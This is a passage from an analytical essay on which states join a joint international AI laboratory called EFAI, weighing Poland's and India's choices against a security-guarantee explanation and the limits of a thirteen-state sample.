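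Poland joined EFAI even though it had the most to lose, and India stayed out even though it had nothing to lose, which is the opposite of what the guarantee explanation would predict. But EFAI is too small, and too closely tied to the EU, for this contrast to settle what either country would do about a $500 billion project.

### How much these cases can show

Thirteen states are a small sample, and the seven founders of EFAI did not decide independently, because they negotiated one agreement and each signature made the next easier. Canada and Germany account for most of the rest. Leicht expected the EU and Canada to take part while Britain, Japan and South Korea hesitated. That has held up fairly well, though Australia, which he also placed in the core, has joined nothing. But he was describing a project some 400 times the size of EFAI.

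Poland shows that states under heavy threat sometimes join, and India shows that states without a guarantee sometimes don't. These cases don't show how much a guarantee changes the odds of joining, because there is no observed case yet of a protected state choosing between a joint AI project and its protector's goodwill. Washington has not publicly opposed any of these projects, and no government has publicly refused an invitation to one.

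If the contributors EFAI names in 2027 include Britain or Japan, EU membership will have mattered less than it seems to now. A more important test would come if the laboratory later asked its members for ten times as many chips to train a general-purpose model. Poland would then have to decide again, with more reason to worry about the American response.
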